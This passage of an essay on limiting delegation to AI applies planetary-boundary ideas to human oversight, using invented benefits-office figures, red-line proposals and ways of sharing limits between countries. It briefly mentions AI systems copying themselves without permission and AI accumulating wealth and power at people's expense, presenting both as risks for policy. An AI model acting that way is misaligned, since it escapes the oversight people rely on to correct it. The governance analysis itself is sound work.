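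Small differences between AI systems can decide whether an office can keep up with reviewing their output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the output of one and 29.6% of the other. At 10,000 decisions a month, the first system would need 3,920 reviews and the second 2,960, so a team that can handle 3,000 could keep up only with the second.

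Reviewers may not notice that they are falling behind. In an experiment cited in the same paper, 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of what might be wrong.

Saturation is easier to reverse than the collapses in the two models. An office can slow its AI down or hire more caseworkers, if experienced people are still available. Offices differ in capacity, so saturation would probably spread through a country gradually, much as lakes with different thresholds turn murky one by one. But it could come suddenly if thousands of offices bought the same faster system in the same year.

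### Whether people would push back

Neither model allows for people who see what is happening and object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička makes this his main complaint against gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. In those scenarios feedback only ever makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks real societies also produce corrective feedback, through strikes, protest movements and new laws.

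Workers have often resisted automation. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Institutions differ too, so the European Union, China and the United States are unlikely to delegate at the same speed or in the same way.

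The criticism of the models is fair, because social pressure in the enrichment paradox can only encourage people to delegate. A backlash, in which people delegate less when they see everyone else doing it, would correspond to a negative δ. Complete dependence would stop being stable only if the backlash were stronger than γK, the pull of an AI that is better than an unskilled person. With γ at 0.5 and K at 0.9, δ would have to be below −0.45. Strong enough resistance could therefore remove the trap, but a more capable AI would take more resistance to overcome.

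It is unclear whether real resistance would be strong enough. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and according to the gradual disempowerment argument, AI would remove this need. People also have to notice a loss before they can fight it. Workers notice when they lose their jobs, but the Polish doctors could hardly have noticed a six-point change in their detection rate unless someone was counting. Resistance therefore seems more likely to protect jobs than the quality of oversight.

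The point about different institutions is stronger. If some countries delegate slowly, they will still have people who can do the work and teach others. That makes a permanent worldwide loss of these skills less likely, though competition between countries could gradually eliminate the difference.

Jedlička doesn't expect smooth change either. In the "social singularity" of the title, people's expectation of very advanced AI causes a sudden break in society, which changes the direction of AI development. The break might stop further delegation, or entrench it if the authorities crushed the opposition. Jedlička gives no way to estimate when the break would come, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time first.

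### How researchers could look for a threshold

Nobody has measured a threshold in delegation for a whole society, and the studies of skill so far could hardly have detected one. Comparing doctors' skills before and after they start using AI gives only two data points, which could fit either a steady decline or a sudden drop. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare skills at many levels of AI use, over a long enough period for those skills to stabilize.

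Battu proposes a test for hysteresis. Researchers would bring similar teams to the same level of AI use by different routes, then give them an unfamiliar problem to solve without AI. For instance, some benefits offices could slowly raise their AI use to 50%, while others raised it to 90% for two years and then cut it back to 50%. If both groups did equally well, past delegation would have had no lasting effect. If the second group did worse, and retraining closed the gap, that group would have lost skills that reducing AI use did not restore.

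Even a clear result would apply only to offices of that kind. To establish a threshold for society, researchers would also have to show that many organisations could tip together. Until then, people who set a limit on delegation can't claim it is just below a known danger point, except where they can measure how much work their own reviewers can check.

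## Who sets the limit and whether it can move

If nobody can identify the point at which delegation to AI becomes dangerous, setting a limit is partly a choice about how much risk to accept, and the people affected may want a say in it. Critics have raised this issue with planetary boundaries since Earth-system scientists published the first ones.

### Experts who choose for everyone

*The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (Biermann and Kim, 2020) reviews the first decade of criticism. Twenty-nine experts, almost all natural scientists and none from the Global South, wrote the 2009 paper that introduced the framework. They didn't systematically consult governments or civil society. They acknowledged that choosing a "safe" distance from danger involves value judgements, but made those judgements themselves.

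Biermann and Kim use water pollution to explain why this matters. If the maximum discharge into a lake is a policy target, politicians weigh clean water against other needs, and voters can punish them for getting it wrong. But if the same number is treated as a natural boundary, experts identify it and politicians only have to obey it. Utrecht University's *Critical review of the planetary-boundary approach* adds that Biermann and Kim worry about what happens once politicians build on the idea, and don't accuse most of the scientists of wanting the power to set limits.

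A global number can also hide who caused the problem. The land boundary requires the world to keep 75% of its original forest. Many European countries cleared their forests centuries ago, so the restriction falls mostly on countries that still have forests to clear. In 2012 Rockström and others tried and failed to get planetary boundaries into the agreements of a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro. According to Biermann and Kim, governments, especially in poorer countries, would not accept putting such limits above goals like ending poverty.

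Some social scientists want societies to set their own limits through public debate, including limits on inequality and exploitation. They see this self-government as a form of freedom. They blame the damage to the Earth on economies that have to keep growing, rather than on humanity in general. They accept that a society might debate limits and still choose none.

This approach probably suits delegation better than it suits the climate, because how much of their own government people want to run is partly a matter of preference, while the temperature at which an ice sheet melts is not. But a vote wouldn't protect everyone. Most voters never claim housing benefit, and they might accept many unread refusals if it lowered their taxes.

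People have worried since the framework was introduced that governments will use up all the room below a limit. When *Nature* published the 2009 paper, its editorial warned that policymakers could use the boundaries to "justify prolonged degradation of the environment". In *Time*, Walsh quoted a similar objection from William Schlesinger, who thought that changes in the Earth's chemistry should cause alarm whether or not a catastrophic threshold was near.

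British radiation rules deal with this by adding a second duty. Employers may not normally expose a radiation worker to more than 20 millisieverts a year, and they must also keep the dose as far below that as is reasonably practicable. A similar rule could require the benefits office to justify every increase in unread refusals, even below its limit.

### Stricter limits to protect people

Rockström, Gupta and colleagues responded to part of this criticism in *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023). They considered the limits needed to keep the Earth stable and those needed to protect people from significant harm, and applied whichever was stricter.

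This is how Rockström and colleagues arrived at the Earth Commission's two limits for warming, a safe limit of 1.5°C and a stricter, just limit of 1.0°C. They estimated that at 1.5°C more than 200 million people could face unprecedented average temperatures, and more than 500 million could face long-term sea-level rise. At 1.0°C, tens of millions already faced extreme humid heat. The world had already warmed by 1.2°C, which was within the safe limit but above the just one. The limit for air pollution also became stricter, because fine particles harm people who breathe them even if the monsoon is unaffected. The researchers found that the world had exceeded seven of their eight combined limits.

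A similar approach would change the limit in the benefits office. Its staff could reread 3,000 refusals before the appeal deadline, which is soon enough for most claimants but not for a family facing eviction next week. The office could keep the general limit of 3,000 but allow no unread refusals for families at risk of losing their homes.

The new limits didn't settle the argument about authority. Tandon (2023) collected reactions in *‘Safe and just’ climate boundary has already been breached, says contested study*. Biermann welcomed the attention to justice but said that defining it was a job for politics. Erle Ellis, an environmental scientist at the University of Maryland, objected that a self-selected group of scientists would now decide both what was safe and what was just. Joyeeta Gupta, one of the study's lead authors, replied that the numbers were a proposal for political debate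 and that "we are not dictating anything to anybody."

Gupta is right that the group can't force anyone to adopt its limits. But the first published number often becomes the one everyone else argues about, so it matters who publishes it.

Biermann and Kim discuss a defence of the framework by Pickering and Persson, who would have experts warn about dangers and be open about the values behind their warnings, while citizens and governments negotiate the targets. Something similar happened with the climate when German government advisers proposed a limit of 2°C in the 1990s and governments formally accepted it in the Paris Agreement of 2015. That took about twenty years, which may be too slow for AI.

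For the benefits office, researchers could measure how many mistakes reviewers miss at different workloads. An elected council could then hear from claimants and caseworkers and decide how many wrong refusals it would tolerate.

### No Holocene for oversight

Human oversight has no past period that could serve as a baseline, as the Holocene does for planetary boundaries. Swiss women couldn't vote in national elections until 1971, and even officials who read every file have refused people out of prejudice or haste.

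Suppose, with invented figures, that an office's caseworkers read every file in 1990 and wrongly refused 12% of claims. Today an AI system decides most claims and wrongly refuses 5%. The office has declined when judged by human involvement, but claimants are better off. Anyone who used 1990 as the reference state would have to explain why people should want to return to it.

But a limit doesn't always need a past baseline. The 2023 limit on fine particles is based on the harm they do to people's health, so setting it didn't require an estimate of how clean the air was in the Holocene. A limit on delegation could start from a minimum standard, even one the society has never met, such as every claimant being able to get a wrong decision corrected in time by someone who understands it.

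A more basic objection is that losing influence may not hurt people. European aristocrats lost much of their relative power during the Industrial Revolution, but many stayed comfortable and most other people eventually gained. On this view, people could own land and shares in an economy run by AI and live off the income, as many pensioners do. The law would protect them from stronger AI systems, just as it now protects each person from the much greater power of everyone else. Some supporters add that AI systems may have interests that deserve weight.

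Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and AI systems control the other 10%. If people's wealth grows by 3% a year and the AI systems' wealth by 6%, people will be about 19 times richer after a century, but their share will have fallen to about 34%. They might be happy with that if everything they wanted was plentiful. They would be worse off if they had to bid against the AI systems for land and energy, the harsher outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe.

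The comparison with pensioners also leaves out why their savings are safe. Pensioners vote, and the judges and police who enforce their rights are people who expect to grow old themselves. It isn't clear who would enforce a person's property rights against far more capable AI systems that did most of the enforcing. The comparison with aristocrats has a similar weakness, because they lost their power to other people.

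The optimistic argument could still be right, but only if courts, police and elections continue to answer to people. That would be a reason to allow a lot of delegation in factories and shops but very little in the institutions that protect everyone's rights.

### A limit that moves with every safeguard

The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group accepts that its boundaries differ between societies, and that the evidence for them is less settled than the physics behind planetary boundaries. Its boundaries can also move outwards as safeguards improve, and AI that helps people check other AI might be one such safeguard.

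The ten caseworkers read 3,000 refusals a month and miss 90 of the 300 mistakes in them. A supplier offers an AI checker that picks out the most doubtful fifth of refusals. The supplier claims that this fifth contains 80% of all mistakes. With the checker, the office could issue 15,000 refusals a month and still have its staff read only 3,000.

| | Refusals a month | Mistakes missed | Share of refusals |
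|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read everything | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| Checker finds 80% of mistakes, as claimed | 15,000 | 660 | 4.4% |
| Checker finds 40% | 15,000 | 1,080 | 7.2% |

Even if the checker works as claimed, the share of refusals that are uncorrected mistakes rises by almost half. If it makes some of the same mistakes as the first system, the share more than doubles. The office might not find out, because staff would no longer read the files the checker had passed.

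Once the office has bought the checker, both the office and the supplier have an incentive to believe it works. The limit will not restrain anyone if it rises with every new safeguard but never falls after a failure.

One test of a movable limit is whether the people responsible have decided in advance what evidence would move it. Before buying the checker, the office could agree that an outside tester will plant 200 known mistakes among real refusals over six months. The limit would rise to 4,500 only if the checker flagged at least 160 of them, and would return to 3,000 if the checker flagged fewer than 140 in a later test. Under the agreement, the limit should also fall automatically when caseworkers leave.

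*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that regulators should set safety requirements in advance, even if developers don't yet know how to meet them. Nuclear regulators already do this by requiring the operator of a new plant to show that serious failures are extremely unlikely, and they don't relax the target because the design is difficult.

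Rules written in advance can turn out to be wrong. If the tester finds that the planted mistakes are much easier to spot than real ones, the office should change the test. It could announce the change and apply it only from the next test, so that nobody could rewrite the rules to overturn a result they disliked.

### Which danger comes first

People who agree on all of this may still want different limits because they fear different things. A Silicon Boundaries research note from October 2026 contains fifteen questions for investors about AI, each with two possible answers. According to Caldecott, five are about the most advanced models, including whether developers should slow down. Three are about the concentration of power, and seven about how people use AI, including for military work.

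This allows 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible sets of beliefs, but people's answers tend to correlate. The note describes seven typical investors by the risk each puts first. The last column below, which is not from the note, lists what each might want from a limit on delegation.

| Type of investor | Risk that comes first | Possible view of a limit on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety first | Catastrophe and loss of control at the frontier | Strict where AI develops or checks other AI |
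| Security first | A rival power gaining a decisive lead | Acceptable only if rivals have one too |
| Fairness first | Harm already reaching workers, children and others | Strict in hiring, schools and benefits |
| Growth first | Moving too slowly and missing the benefits | As loose as possible |
| Power spread | A few firms or states controlling AI | Strict on dependence on one supplier |
| Self-reliance | Dependence on foreign models, chips and clouds | Strict on foreign systems in public services |
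| Capital discipline | Investment running far ahead of returns | No strong view |

None of the seven treats the gradual loss of human influence as its main concern. "Safety first" covers loss of control at the frontier of AI development, not in ordinary offices. "Power spread" is about which firms and states hold power, but a country could have many competing AI companies and still leave few decisions to people.

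Investors are also a narrow group to ask. Caseworkers and claimants would probably have different questions, so a public version of the exercise should let them write some.

Caldecott reports that a coalition of investors with more than $11 trillion in assets agreed in October 2026 on what it expects from companies' AI governance, such as published policies and board oversight. The coalition took no position on more divisive questions, such as who should pay when AI displaces workers. People may find it easier to agree on a rule if they can support it for different reasons. A yearly drill in which a public service runs without its AI could appeal to people worried about loss of control, powerful suppliers or foreign technology, even if they disagree about which danger is worst.

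### Limits and red lines

The best-known alternative to a graded limit is a red line, an outright ban on a particular use or behaviour of AI. The EU's AI Act already bans some uses, including public social scoring. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* gives three properties of a good red line: the behaviour is clearly defined, it is obviously unacceptable, and the ban applies everywhere. A ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission meets these criteria fairly well. A ban on helping people build weapons of mass destruction is harder to define, because what counts as help depends on what the person already knows. A ban on discrimination is hard to apply everywhere because countries protect different groups.

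*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests handling grey areas by drawing one line around what is definitely acceptable and another around what definitely isn't, then using case studies to narrow the gap. This gap looks like the zone of increasing risk in the planetary boundaries framework, but the uncertainty is different because regulators can reduce it by writing a better definition. Scientists can shrink the zone of increasing risk only by learning more about the Earth.

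Red lines are usually easier to enforce than graded limits. Regulators can demand proof of compliance before a company releases a system, and one clear violation is enough for a penalty. A graded limit needs continual measurement, and much of the data comes from the organisations being measured.

This advantage shrinks when the ban concerns human control. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a discussion among 76 experts in London in December 2025. Many of their proposals required a person to approve what AI does, for example before it acts on a power grid or attacks a human target. But in the military case, they warned that outsiders would struggle to tell whether the person had considered the decision or only rubber-stamped it.

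For instance, each caseworker could go from signing 15 refusals a day to signing 200 without breaking a ban on refusals that lack a caseworker's signature.

Red lines are weakest against slow change of this kind. The experts in London had trouble choosing a threshold for AI that improves AI, because companies already use AI for this and any line through a continuous process would look arbitrary. Some also feared that regulators might never act if they waited for quantified proof of psychological harm, which is often delayed and varies between people. A graded limit is also partly arbitrary, but tracking change against it can reveal that reviewers have half as much time per file as they had last year, which is a reason to step in before anyone crosses a line.

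A ban and a graded limit could work together. A ban makes sense where a single act could be disastrous, such as an AI system launching a nuclear weapon, because even one launch is unacceptable. A graded limit makes more sense for housing claims, where one unread refusal does limited harm but a hundred thousand might leave nobody able to check the system.

### Ozone and fertiliser

The ozone layer is the main success among the nine planetary processes. Governments signed a convention to protect it in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and have since ended almost all production and use of the substances that deplete it. The layer is now inside its boundary, though its recovery has slowed.

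The treaty came more than twenty years before the planetary boundaries framework, so this isn't evidence that the framework works. Biermann and Kim think the ozone boundary added little to the treaty. Since the framework was published, the number of crossed boundaries has risen from three to seven, partly because of better measurement, and all seven are getting worse. Nobody knows what would have happened without the framework, but publishing the limits hasn't been enough to keep people within them.

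Ozone depletion was an unusually manageable problem. The damage came mainly from one family of industrial chemicals, which a fairly small number of companies made. Those companies could develop substitutes, so people kept their refrigerators and barely noticed the change. Governments hardly disagreed about the goal of fully restoring the ozone layer, and the treaty gave poorer countries more time and money to comply.

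Delegation has few of these advantages. Millions of organisations delegate to AI for many purposes, and nobody wants the total to be zero. The usual substitute for an AI system is a person, who costs more and works more slowly. The benefits of delegating come at once, but a loss of skill or influence may take years to appear.

Delegation is more like nitrogen fertiliser, which farmers everywhere use for good reasons and which does more harm in some places than in others. In 2009, scientists set the limit at 35 million tonnes of nitrogen taken from the air each year, when people were taking about 121 million. In the latest figures, the limit is 62 million tonnes and people take 165 million. The limit has almost doubled, but people now exceed it by about 103 million tonnes, up from 86 million, though the two pairs of figures may not be fully comparable.

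Biermann and Kim cite nitrogen as a case where the framework does help, because it draws attention to a problem that governments have largely neglected. A limit on delegation might likewise alert people to a problem long before it restrained anyone.

A few kinds of delegation do look more like ozone. Only a handful of governments, for example, could let AI launch nuclear weapons, and they already have people who do that job. A treaty on nuclear launch alone would be much simpler than one on delegation in general.

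### Sharing a limit between countries and firms

A global limit restrains people only when each country and company knows its share. Biermann and Kim describe several attempts to divide planetary boundaries. Researchers have calculated shares for Sweden and Switzerland based on population. Others tried to work out a fair share for the European Union and concluded that this was "neither feasible nor desirable". They preferred to focus on the region's damaging activities.

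Suppose the world had only two countries and let AI make one billion decisions a year without human review. The rich country has 10 million people and 150,000 qualified reviewers, and accounts for 90% of today's unreviewed decisions. The poorer one has 90 million people and 50,000 qualified reviewers, and accounts for the other 10%.

| Rule for dividing the limit | Rich country | Poorer country |
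|---|---|---|
| Equal share per person | 100 million | 900 million |
| In proportion to reviewers | 750 million | 250 million |
| In proportion to present use | 900 million | 100 million |

Dividing the limit equally per person would give most of the unreviewed decisions to the country least able to correct them, though it seems fair. Dividing it by the number of reviewers is more cautious, but it gives a smaller share to a country with too few doctors and caseworkers, which may have the most to gain from AI. Dividing it by current use favours countries that delegated first, much as the forest boundary favours countries that cleared their land early.

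Dividing delegation like this may be a mistake. A tonne of CO2 from one country leaves less room for another's emissions, because both share an atmosphere. But a benefits refusal that nobody reads in Leeds doesn't make it harder to check one in Lyon, unless the two offices rely on the same experts or AI supplier. Countries could instead agree on a common test, for example that every benefits service must be able to return to human decisions within a month. Each country would then work out its own limit, and one that trained more caseworkers could delegate more without reducing how much its neighbours could delegate.

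Countries would still need to agree on the test. If one country let its companies skip the drills and dismiss the reserve staff, those companies could undercut competitors elsewhere, and other governments would face pressure to relax the rules.

A common test would also have to follow decisions across borders and between companies. A study cited by Biermann and Kim found that about half of the environmental impact of Swiss consumption happens abroad. Similarly, a Swiss bank could pay a foreign company to decide its loan applications with AI, and truthfully report that staff in its own offices make no decisions with AI. Regulators could prevent this by counting each decision against the organisation the customer applied to, whichever company ran the software. The bank would then have to show that it could decide those loans itself if the foreign company stopped.
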